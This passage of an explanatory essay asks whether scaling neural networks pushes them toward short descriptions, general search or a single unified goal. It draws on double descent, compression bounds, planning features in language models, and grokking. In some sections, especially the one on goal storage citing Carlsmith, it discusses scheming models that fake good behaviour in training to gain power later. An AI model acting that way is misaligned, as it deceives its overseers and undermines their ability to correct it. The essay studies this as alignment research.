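Belkin and colleagues attributed their results to smoothness, which they measured with a norm. In one example, they fitted curves to ten points using random features. The norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looked smoother. They did not measure how many bits it would take to describe either curve.

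A function with a short description is not necessarily smooth. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* gave the example of a tall square wave, which takes only a few words to describe but jumps abruptly between two values. Similarly, a very short program can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but changing any single bit changes the answer. Conversely, a gently wandering random curve is smooth but has no short description.

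Small weights are another separate property. In many networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying all the weights in one layer by ten doesn't change any classification. Rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens the network's description without making its function smoother.

If gradient descent mainly favours smoothness, double descent gives little reason to expect a single planner to replace many rules. The same commenter pointed out that smooth functions and planners could both be compressible, but in different ways. And even if one general method could in principle summarize a function, the function doesn't necessarily contain that method, so it might not apply the method to an unfamiliar case.

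### Evidence about short descriptions

Researchers have looked for a bias toward functions with short descriptions in untrained networks with random parameters. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that such networks compute simple functions much more often than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that this bias is strong enough to offset the enormous number of complex functions.

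For example, a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 128 possible input combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. At most $2^k$ of these have a description of exactly $k$ bits in a given code. If all functions were equally likely, nearly all the probability would belong to functions with no short description. If a function with a $k$-bit description instead has a probability of about $2^{-k}$, each extra bit can double the number of functions but halves the probability of each, so the two effects cancel out. Functions with short descriptions then have a real chance of appearing, and the training data can rule out the ones that don't fit.

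In 2019 De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd used a measure closer to smoothness to study wide random networks that classify strings of bits. They proved that, for a string of $n$ bits, on average at least about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ bits must be changed to reach the nearest string with a different classification. For 1,000 bits, that is roughly five changes, whereas with a completely random function, changing a single bit would almost always be enough if the right bit were chosen. This bias works against the odd-or-even rule, even though a very short program can compute that rule.

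These studies suggest that a network's design biases it toward simple functions, but they don't establish that the bias grows with the number of parameters.

Generalization bounds provide a more direct connection between size and description length. These are mathematical guarantees about performance on new data. Suppose that someone chooses a code before seeing the data, and that a trained model takes $C$ bits to write down in that code. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

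$$\text{expected loss on new data}\leq \text{training loss}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits can do at most about 0.08 worse on new data than in training. For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, the limit is about 0.26. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a large model can have a strong guarantee if it compresses well.

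*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that bounds of this general type can follow double descent. In the second descent, larger models have about the same training error as smaller ones but can be more compressible. Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models and reported in 2024 that larger models were more compressible and had better guarantees. Of these results, this one best supports Hubinger's view because it concerns code length rather than smoothness.

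But a more compressible model can have a longer description. Suppose one model has 1 billion parameters and compresses to 4 bits per parameter, while another has 10 billion and compresses to 1 bit per parameter. The larger model is four times as compressible, but it takes 10 billion bits to describe, compared with 4 billion. Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied language models whose training data grows in proportion to their parameter count. They derived guarantees that improve with size, partly because larger models lose less accuracy when rounded to a given number of bits per parameter. That can happen while the total description gets longer.

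Even a shorter total description would not show which parts of the model had become shorter. A language model might compress its knowledge of grammar and geography efficiently and still keep many separate rules for how to behave.

### Adding width and adding depth

Developers can enlarge a network by adding units to each layer, which makes it wider, or by adding layers, which makes it deeper. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested width and depth separately. They also compared trained networks with random ones, which they found by repeatedly drawing random parameters and keeping only the networks that classified every training image correctly. This method is practical only for tiny problems, so they used at most a few dozen training images from two categories, such as the digits 0 and 7, or birds and ships.

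With 16 training images of 0s and 7s, trained networks classified 96.3% of new images correctly on average, compared with about 83% for the random ones. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods. Peleg and Hein traced the earlier result to starting weights so large that gradient descent almost stopped before it finished improving the solution.

Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but left the random ones about the same. A random wide network was also no more likely to fit the training images than a random narrow one. The benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. A larger margin means that images are farther from the boundary where the network's answer changes. This supports the claim that size can strengthen the bias of training, but a margin measures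 robustness to small changes, not the length of a description.

The narrowest network could also represent a good solution. When Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, it reached weights that fitted the data and performed well on new images. With only a few training images, gradient descent didn't find weights that good. The extra width made a good solution easier to find.

Depth had a different effect. As Peleg and Hein added layers, the random networks got worse, and the trained ones got worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images, which suggests they tend to compute more complex functions. Peleg and Hein don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks can perform very well with enough data.

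Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a problem in which a short solution is easy to define. The learner has to recover a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. In their experiments, the table had five rows and five columns, and the learner received 15 measurements. Each entry was the product of one number for its row and one for its column, a property called rank one, so ten numbers are enough to describe all 25 entries. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is their inner size.

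They proved that random solutions that fit the measurements get worse as width increases. In the limit, they are no better than random solutions that ignore the measurements. This happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the table. Gradient descent avoided this problem in the experiments, and for two of the three types of network it recovered the table well at every width.

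The random solutions improved as the networks got deeper. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a table close to rank one, so in a deep network most of the random solutions that fit the measurements are also close to the right answer. The proof applies to networks without nonlinear activations. It also assumes that the true table has rank one, which is the kind of table deep networks are biased toward. That may be why Peleg and Hein, who used images, found the opposite.

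The width result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a larger space of solutions is enough to produce a simpler one. The wide network can represent every rank-one table, but these make up a vanishing share of the solutions that fit, so finding one requires a training method that favours them. Berchenko (2024), however, argues in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* that simplicity bias doesn't depend on the optimizer, and that it works differently in wide, shallow networks and deep, narrow ones.

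Hubinger's 2024 argument also applies better to depth than to width, because extra layers let a network carry out more steps in sequence, while extra width mainly lets it do more at once. So knowing that one model has ten times as many parameters as another isn't enough to predict which has the stronger preference for short algorithms.

### Why it matters how developers scale width

The effect of width also depends on how developers adjust the other settings as they add units. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

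$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k\,\phi(w_k\cdot x).$$

Each unit computes a feature of the input using its weights $w_k$, and the network adds the features with coefficients $a_k$. At the start of training, these coefficients are random and have mixed signs, so the sum is typically about $\sqrt m$ in size. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ keeps the output at a normal size.

Gradient descent changes each unit's weights in proportion to their effect on the output, which is about $1/\sqrt m$. These small changes all push the output in the same direction, so together they alter it by about

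$$m\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}=1.$$

The output can therefore change as much as training requires while each unit barely changes. As $m$ grows, the features stay closer to their random starting values. Training mostly finds a combination of these initial features, much as in the random-feature model that Belkin and colleagues used.

Now suppose developers divide the sum by $m$ instead and multiply the learning rate by $m$. Each unit's effect on the output is about $1/m$, so its weights change by about $m\times 1/m=1$. The total effect on the output is still about 1, but the features now change substantially however wide the network is.

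In the limit where features hardly change, training on one task can't give the network new features to use in another. A shared planner has to be learned, so a network in this limit could not build one, however many tasks it had. In the limit where features keep changing, useful structure from one task can become available to others. Real networks have a finite width and may fall between the two limits. Researchers who compare narrow and wide networks therefore need to know how the developers set the learning rate and starting weights, because some choices can make added width suppress the feature learning that a shared planner requires.

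### More data can favour more complex solutions

Developers usually add training data as they add parameters, and data can affect the preferred solution differently. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total has one part for the model and another for the information the model fails to predict. For a dataset with $N$ examples, an ideal learner minimizes

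$$L+N\cdot D,$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's description in bits and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a simple rule takes 500 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a more complex rule takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per example. The complex rule takes 4,500 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits on each example, so it becomes the better choice once there are more than $4{,}500/0.2=22{,}500$ examples. With more data, a learner can end up with a more complex solution even though its preference for short descriptions hasn't changed.

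Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort pictures of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise, but the pictures also contained other clues. In one version, the digit's colour was a simple clue that would be unreliable in other data. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, and with more pictures they switched to shape.

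In another version, the extra clue was a small watermark at the edge of each picture. The watermarks helped predict the label, but the network had to learn each pattern separately. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, but those trained on more data relied on the watermarks, which fail in unfamiliar settings. Across all the variations the researchers tried, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched closely matched the predictions (correlation 0.976).

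The watermarks are like a list of task-specific rules, because each is useful only where it appears. More data led the networks to learn that list, although a more general solution was available. The same could happen in the invented example of 1,000 tasks, where the shared solution takes 250,000 bits and the separate rules take 2,000,000. If the shared solution is slightly less accurate and so needs 0.001 more bits per example, the separate rules give the shorter total description after 1.75 billion examples. This applies when developers add more examples of the same tasks. Adding new tasks could have the opposite effect, because the separate rules would then take more bits too.

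If Hubinger is right, adding parameters while keeping the data fixed pushes a network toward shorter solutions. Adding data without adding parameters can push it toward longer ones. When developers increase both, the result depends on which effect is stronger. The main experiments by Marty and colleagues varied the data and the clues but not the size of the network.

Network size could still affect their calculation through $L$. They estimate a solution's description length by adding up the extra prediction errors a network makes while learning it, so a solution counts as simple if that particular network needs few examples to learn it. A larger network might learn a shared solution from fewer examples, or it might learn the separate rules faster, as networks with spare capacity did when they memorized random answers. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions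 easier to learn later, because the network already contains some of the structure those solutions need. A planner or a long list of exceptions could then take far fewer bits to learn in fine-tuning than from scratch.

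## Checking whether the simplest solution is a single goal

Even if training favours solutions with short descriptions, that leads to a shared goal only if the shortest solution contains one and the alternatives are longer by enough to matter. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the shortest solution is search with a simple objective. The alternative he considered was a collection of separate computations, each triggered by a particular situation and steering toward whatever earned reward there. He thought this could probably be ruled out as a "much less compact policy-encoding".

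He argues that a search procedure is shorter than a large set of rules, and that the search would serve only one or a few simple objectives. The first claim could be true of a network even if the second is not.

### What search costs a network

Ivan Vendrov's 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the first claim. Vendrov defines search as a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. He agrees that search usually gives the shortest program if running time doesn't matter. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort takes a line or two to write, but it needs about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average to sort 20 different items.

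Gradient descent has to work within a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short programs strongly enough to justify using much of this computation for search.

He limits the conclusion in two ways. A network could still represent an outcome and steer toward it without searching, as a thermostat does when it compares the current temperature with the desired one. Search could also work better than a direct method in environments with few regularities to learn as shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

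Humans seem to be a counterexample, but Vendrov points out that evolution has to pass its instructions for building a brain through DNA, a limit known as the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can carry at most about 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. A species that evolves a larger brain still has to grow it from a genome of roughly the same length, so the pressure to compress remains. When developers enlarge a neural network, however, training can set each new parameter directly. Vendrov notes that a similar bottleneck could appear in future training methods, for example if developers spread training over many machines with slow connections between them.

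One commenter thought Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck, because search is so useful that humans would probably have needed it anyway. Vendrov replied that human success may owe more to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge, than to individual skill at search. He also pointed to AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft extremely well and which he thinks very likely doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts.

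### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that people who doubt search often picture a crude form of it. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean any procedure that takes a goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a procedure can ignore most of the constraints at first, solve the easier problem that remains, and add the other constraints back later, without listing and comparing complete plans. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries might first find a free hour, then pick a shop near wherever they will be.

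This technique, called problem relaxation, can generate shortcuts for many kinds of problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, and the length of that line indicates which corridors to try first. Wentworth also argues that such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a full calendar limits a trip to the cinema as much as a trip to the shops. One set of shortcuts can therefore make search efficient for many goals.

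His other argument is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A network that stores one procedure for all subproblems needs less code than one that stores a separate procedure for each.

Vendrov partly conceded in the comments on Wentworth's post. He said that general methods for generating shortcuts were a strong argument for expecting efficient forms of search, and that the post had changed his view substantially. But he thought the recursive argument applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly, not to transformers.

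Vendrov also argued that gradient descent with weight decay favours small weights rather than short descriptions. Wentworth had argued that a solution needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible networks and is easier for training to find. Vendrov replied that, if this were right, a network with a tenth or even a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters should be trainable to imitate it. In practice, he said, performance fell dramatically after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought that half was already a lot of free parameters. He added that the freedom might lie in combinations of parameters, in which case nobody could simply delete the spare ones. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that the pressure towards small weights might be similar to the pressure towards short descriptions, and Vendrov said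 that proof of this would change his mind.

Wentworth makes a good case that search can be feasible, but his reply weakens the second claim, that the search would serve one simple objective. A route-finder that plans a trip by solving subproblems has to work for different destinations, such as Sacramento and Seattle. This generality makes the procedure compact, and it also lets the procedure serve many goals.

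### Whether a larger network would stop searching

In 2019 Rohin Shah suggested that search might disappear as a network grows. He was discussing chess with a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", who suspected that AlphaZero's neural network did some search internally, in addition to the search its programmers had built around it. Shah thought that with enough capacity and training, a very large collection of learned heuristics could play well without any search. If a network seemed to run something like a tree search, he suspected that a larger network trained the same way would not.

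Another participant proposed a game that heuristics shouldn't be able to solve. It starts with a random string of characters. On each turn the player adds an A or a B, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides whether the player has won. There are only 1,024 sequences of moves to try, but no known pattern predicts which will win, and there are far too many starting strings to memorize. Shah agreed that his claim should cover only "realistic" tasks, but said he didn't yet know how to define that term.

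His suggestion conflicts with the idea that a larger network searches more because it has room for a planner. But both effects could occur at different sizes. A small network might be unable to fit a planner, a larger one might fit one and use it, and a still larger one might have learned enough good responses that it rarely needs to plan. The size at which planning becomes rare would depend on how varied the tasks are. Shah also thought that a system built this way could be broadly capable without a clearly separate objective, so nobody could point to one goal that it pursues in unfamiliar situations.

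### Loops and reasoning models

A network needs extra layers and storage to repeat a step within a single forward pass, the computation that turns an input into one output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extending a plan by one move takes ten layers and 10,000 bits of stored instructions. A plain network that looks six moves ahead needs six successive copies of these instructions, so it uses 60 layers and 60,000 bits. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so it can do many similar computations in parallel without extra copies. Steps that depend on one another still need successive layers.

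Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can repeat the procedure without storing extra copies of it. They run the network once for every token they generate, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs. If the network in Vendrov's illustration generated 1,000 tokens, it would have 50,000 steps in sequence instead of 50, with no increase in parameters. The planner in the example could then need 10,000 bits instead of 60,000. Vendrov made an exception for recurrent networks, so much of his objection to the recursive argument doesn't apply to reasoning models.

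Reasoning in text doesn't remove all of a model's limits on sequential computation. Later layers can pass their results back to earlier ones only through the token they choose, and a token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A plan that is hard to put into words may therefore be hard to carry forward. Models also learn much of what they know in pretraining, where the text is already written and the network predicts each token in one pass. Training can reward a long search only when the model generates its own reasoning, which happens mainly in reinforcement learning. Even with unlimited steps, a model might not prefer short programs to long ones.

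A small model can partly make up for having few layers by writing out longer reasoning, so it may be able to run a shared planner that wouldn't fit in a single pass. This weakens one reason to expect larger networks to behave in a more unified way, which is that only they have room to plan.

### Planning inside models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning that language models do without writing it down. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if it had an internal representation of a later word that caused it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit.

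For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". An inability to work out the later word doesn't fully explain the failures, since on a similar task with numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the right answer and still write "there are 1 dog".

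The researchers then identified internal features that represented "accountant" before the model had written "an" or "accountant". When they switched these features off in models that had succeeded, those models got worse at choosing "an". When they amplified the features fivefold in models that had failed, those models did much better. This also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so a weaker form of the mechanism was present in models too small to use it reliably.

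Planning over longer distances was much rarer. The larger models completed couplets with a correct rhyme more than half the time, and they often identified a rhyme in advance, but they didn't shape the rest of the line to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku did, choosing "rabbit" as a rhyme and building the line around it.

A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that such information appeared at line breaks as models grew, in all three model families it covers. Whether the information affected the output depended on architecture as well as size.

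More detailed evidence of planning comes from networks that play games. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Steering the network's weights made its internal plan extend farther without fading, and the network then solved a level. Chess networks that play better than any human also look a few moves ahead.

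These results support the view that larger language models plan more, at least up to 14 billion parameters. They show no sign of the decline that Shah predicted, but don't rule it out in much larger models or over longer training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a substantial gap remains between explaining a behaviour in a small model such as GPT-2 and explaining planning in the most capable systems. The results are also evidence about planning skill, not a shared goal, because the models aimed for a different word in almost every sentence.

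### How many bits a goal takes

In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the resources needed to represent a goal. He distinguishes two measures of simplicity. One is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in ordinary code. The other is the number of parameters the network uses. He prefers the second because parameters are a resource that training certainly has to allocate.

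Carlsmith first puts a limit on the cost of a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts that complex, and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. That leaves on average

$$\frac{0.01\times 10^{12}}{10^{4}}=10^{6}$$

parameters for each concept, or a millionth of the model. He considers even this estimate conservative.

But a model that has learned about honesty from its training text already represents the concept. To make honesty a goal, it only needs to mark that concept as the thing to aim for. Carlsmith imagines the concepts as entries in a database and the goal as a pointer to one of them. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, each can have a different 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, a pointer takes 50 parameters, or one 20-billionth of the model's total.

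The number of concepts, $2^{50}$, is deliberately large. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model couldn't separately store even one bit for each concept. With a million concepts, a pointer would take only 20 bits.

A thousand separate goals would then take up 50,000 parameters, or one part in 20 million of the model. That fraction shrinks as models grow, because doubling the number of concepts adds only one bit to each pointer. In a model with a thousand times as many parameters and concepts, each pointer would take about 60 bits instead of 50. Even if the original model stored each goal without reusing its concepts, at a million parameters per goal, a thousand goals would take up only 0.1% of its parameters.

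Hanna and Ameisen's results offer some support for the idea that targets reuse existing concepts. The planning features they found seemed to represent just the planned word, and weren't specific to planning. But using a concept to choose the next few words is much simpler than pursuing it as a lasting goal, and Carlsmith himself doubts that people should rely much on the picture of pointers and databases. His estimate also leaves out the machinery that decides which goal applies when, and what to do when two conflict. That machinery may be small if every prompt makes the task obvious, but it may be far larger than the pointers if an agent has to balance a thousand aims at once.

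A single goal also requires extra computation on each task. Carlsmith discusses this for a scheming model, which has to reason from its real goal to the conclusion that it should behave well in training. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps available for an input, it uses 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith compares this with the 0.0001% of the parameters that a simpler goal might save, and guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving. Similarly, a model with one very general goal has to work out each time why sorting a list or translating a menu serves that goal, while a model with a separate target for the task can start straight away. Carlsmith warns that the comparison may not hold for models that reuse their weights, reason about several things in parallel, or remember a conclusion instead of deriving it again.

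### Whether training can act on such small differences

If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, a large model faces almost no pressure to unify its goals. In the invented example, replacing a thousand separate targets with one goal saves 49,000 bits, the storage of about 14,000 parameters. Extended to a trillion parameters, the Chinchilla formula predicts that adding 14,000 more would lower the loss by about 0.00000000015 nats per token. A difference that small could still matter if training is sensitive enough, but Carlsmith thinks such differences could easily be "in the noise" compared with accidental choices, such as when developers stop training.

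Wentworth's argument about the space of possible networks gives a different answer. Suppose each parameter that a solution depends on has to fall in a particular half of its range. A solution that depends on $k$ parameters then occupies a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the space. The ratio between two solutions is

$$\frac{2^{-k_1}}{2^{-k_2}}=2^{\,k_2-k_1},$$

and the total number of parameters doesn't appear in it. A solution that needs 50 fewer parameters fills about a million billion times as much of the space, whether the network has a million parameters or a trillion. If training chose networks in proportion to the space they fill, even one extra pointer could matter a great deal, and making the network larger wouldn't change that.

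Part of this advantage disappears because many different targets can produce the same behaviour in training. A model that sorts lists could be aiming for an ordered list, or for whatever a test program accepts. If about a million concepts would work as the target for a task, training only has to find one of them, which effectively reduces the information needed to specify a target from 50 bits to about 30. Separate targets for a thousand tasks would still take about 30,000 bits, so a single goal keeps a very large advantage in this calculation.

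The less well-supported assumption is that training samples from the space of solutions. In most of the wide networks that Alexander and colleagues tested, gradient descent found much better solutions than random sampling did. Carlsmith also declines to assume that a model's simplicity affects how likely training is to select it. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point, and if separate targets work well early on, there may be no pressure to replace them.

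The same doubt applies to the opposite argument, that larger networks should be less unified because there are many more ways to have scattered goals than to have one, and a larger network can represent more of them. Belrose and Pope (2024) show the problem with this type of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Far more functions memorize a training set than generalize from it, and a larger network can represent more of the functions that memorize, so counting predicts that larger networks should generalize worse. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better. The number of possible arrangements of goals is therefore weak evidence about which one a large network will learn.

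### Whether greater intelligence simplifies goals

In 2024, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason to expect more capable models to have simpler goals. He was reconstructing an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and said he didn't necessarily endorse it. The argument is about intelligence, but it bears on size because larger models are generally more capable.

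The argument's first premise is that intelligence involves finding patterns, which lets a mind represent the world more compactly. A scientist who knows a law can store the law and its exceptions instead of every observation. The second premise is that the simplest goals have few restrictions on where they apply and can be scored by adding up many separate parts. Filling the universe with copies of some small pattern is one such goal. If a mind compresses all its representations as it becomes more intelligent, and its goals are among those representations, then its goals should move toward this simpler kind. Ngo compares this to moral philosophers who replace a long list of values with the single principle of maximizing pleasure.

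A critic replied that a shorter description doesn't make the goal itself simpler. For example, an AI might have the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. After learning the concept of an even number, it can state this goal in fewer bits, but it will still pick the same numbers. In the critic's view, a better ontology (the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world) shortens the descriptions of nearly all goals without favouring the simple ones.

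Ngo answered that some goals don't survive a change of concepts intact. Someone who believed the earth was flat might have wanted to reach its edge. To keep exactly that goal after learning that the earth is round, they would have to maintain an imaginary physics in which an edge exists. It's easier to adopt a similar goal that makes sense, such as reaching the poles or going into space. Ngo thinks that if this happens repeatedly, goals will drift toward whatever is simple to express in the new concepts.

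This reply works best for goals that depend on a mistake. The goal of picking even numbers contained no mistake to correct, and most tasks people give to language models are more like that one. Another commenter observed that smarter minds also acquire more things to want. A dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled organism, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. So the whole set of goals could take longer to describe even if each goal became shorter.

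The argument also assumes that compression replaces the old representations. Ngo himself questioned this assumption, using the example of a park ranger who learns about evolution. The theory explains many facts about the park's animals, but the ranger still remembers those facts because deriving them each time would be slow. The ranger's knowledge becomes better organized but takes up no less space. One commenter argued that minds in general have no need to discard detailed, useful representations if they have enough storage. This favours the view that larger networks face less pressure to unify their goals, since extra storage makes it easier to keep the details.

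There may also be less reason to compress goals than beliefs. Simple theories are useful because they can capture regular patterns in the world. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't extend easily to goals, because there are no true goals for a simple theory to match unless some form of moral realism is true. Ngo replies, first, that goals and beliefs aren't cleanly separate, since wanting something is close to believing that it would be good, and second, that an agent with conflicting goals needs some way to settle the conflicts, for which a unifying principle is useful. The second reply gives a reason to unify goals that is unrelated to storage. This reason should be strongest in agents that pursue several aims over a long period, but it is weak for a model that handles one request at a time.

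Even if Ngo's reconstruction is right, it doesn't imply that an AI would have a single goal. He told one commenter that he never claimed a very intelligent AI would have only one, and that the argument works equally well if it has many. An AI could have many simple goals, and at 50 bits each they would still take little storage.

### One planner that takes its goal from the prompt

A network doesn't have to store the target if the prompt supplies it. Wentworth's example of general problem-solving is a colleague, Benito, whose work included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting a website's moderation policies and shipping books in time for Christmas. Benito could use the same ability for each job because someone could give him a new goal. A language model that receives a new instruction with every request is in a similar position.

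In the invented example, the goal takes up 1,000 of the 250,000 bits in the fully shared solution. Without the stored goal, the solution takes 249,000 bits plus whatever the network needs to read a target from the prompt. If reading the target takes fewer than 1,000 bits, this solution is the shortest of all. A model that has learned to predict text already has to interpret requests, so most of that ability may require no extra bits.

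One commenter on Wentworth's compactness claim made a similar argument. Search saves space because a network can store a way of generating plans instead of the plans themselves. The commenter argued that a network can likewise store a way of generating goals from the situation instead of one fixed goal. Such a model would search, but its goals would still vary with the situation, much as they would in a model made of separate rules.

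Another commenter thought this was partly a dispute about words. A person who wants to win will try to checkmate a king in one game and score goals in another, and it seems reasonable to call winning the goal in both. In the same way, a model that takes its targets from prompts might have the shared goal of doing what it's asked. Whether it does should show when instructions are missing, vague or in conflict. A model whose goal is to satisfy the user would try to find out what the user meant, while one that just passes the latest target to its planner would have no reason to.

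A separate goal input also has drawbacks. Belrose and Pope quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that completely separating a goal from the machinery for achieving it is inefficient. The network has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case it's needed for another, and it can't take full advantage of the patterns in any one task. A larger network has more room for that information, but also for specialized methods for its most common tasks. It might therefore use learned routines for familiar requests and a general planner for unusual ones.

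## Varying model size when memorizing and generalizing both fit the data

Researchers can test whether larger networks rely more on stored training examples by training them on small problems with a known general method. A network that has learned the method gets new cases right, while one that has only stored the examples gets them wrong.

### Why some networks memorize first and generalize later

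One such problem is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 100 plus 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network can learn every training example of such a problem while doing no better than chance on new ones, then get the new ones right after much more training. This late switch from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines the general method inside such networks, which amounts to turning the numbers into angles and adding them.

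Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch through weight decay, the penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\text{prediction error}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of all the network's weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. A network can contain a memorizing mechanism and a general one at the same time. Training gradually strengthens whichever gives more confidence for a given norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one. Grokking happens when the general mechanism is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

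The amount of training data determines which mechanism is more efficient. A general method for adding on a clock already covers any new sum, so it needs no extra norm when the dataset grows. A memorizing mechanism has to change for almost every new example. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorizing is more efficient below a critical dataset size and the general method is more efficient above it. The reasoning resembles the inequality $K(r-e)>g$, with norm in place of bits.

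The researchers tested the prediction by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough real data that the networks relied almost entirely on the general method. As the amount of data grew, the norm needed for a given level of confidence rose in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the others.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general method it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums and then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from perfect to near zero, although the subset was consistent with the general method. The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The theory predicts this too, because changing that strength, $\alpha$, changes the penalty on norm equally for both mechanisms. Stronger weight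 decay should make the switch happen sooner without affecting which mechanism the network ends up using.

Some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay. They also point out that modular addition has no mechanisms between full memorization and full generalization, whereas a language model has many mechanisms that each contribute something.

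### Larger networks on the same problem

Varma's theory makes no prediction about network size, but Huang, Hu and colleagues extended it in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) by training transformers of different widths on 2,000 to 4,000 sums. All of the networks had enough room to memorize their training data, and did so quickly. The widest needed about 3,000 sums to generalize almost perfectly, while one half as wide needed about 4,000. The larger network needed less data to stop relying on memory even though it had more room to memorize, which supports the view that size favours general solutions. Part of the difference might be how fast the networks generalized, though. Varma and colleagues guessed that many of their own runs that generalized partially or not at all would have generalized further with more training.

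Huang and colleagues also gave networks a second task that had no general solution, a set of subtraction problems with random answers. Small networks trained on both tasks stopped generalizing on addition. To generalize well, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone. They attribute this to a network with far more capacity than its data require being able to devote some of it to the general method. This argument for size is unusual in that spare capacity helps a network generalize. But if small networks simply lacked capacity, the size required should have depended on the number of random answers, and varying that number from 3,000 to 6,000 barely affected it.

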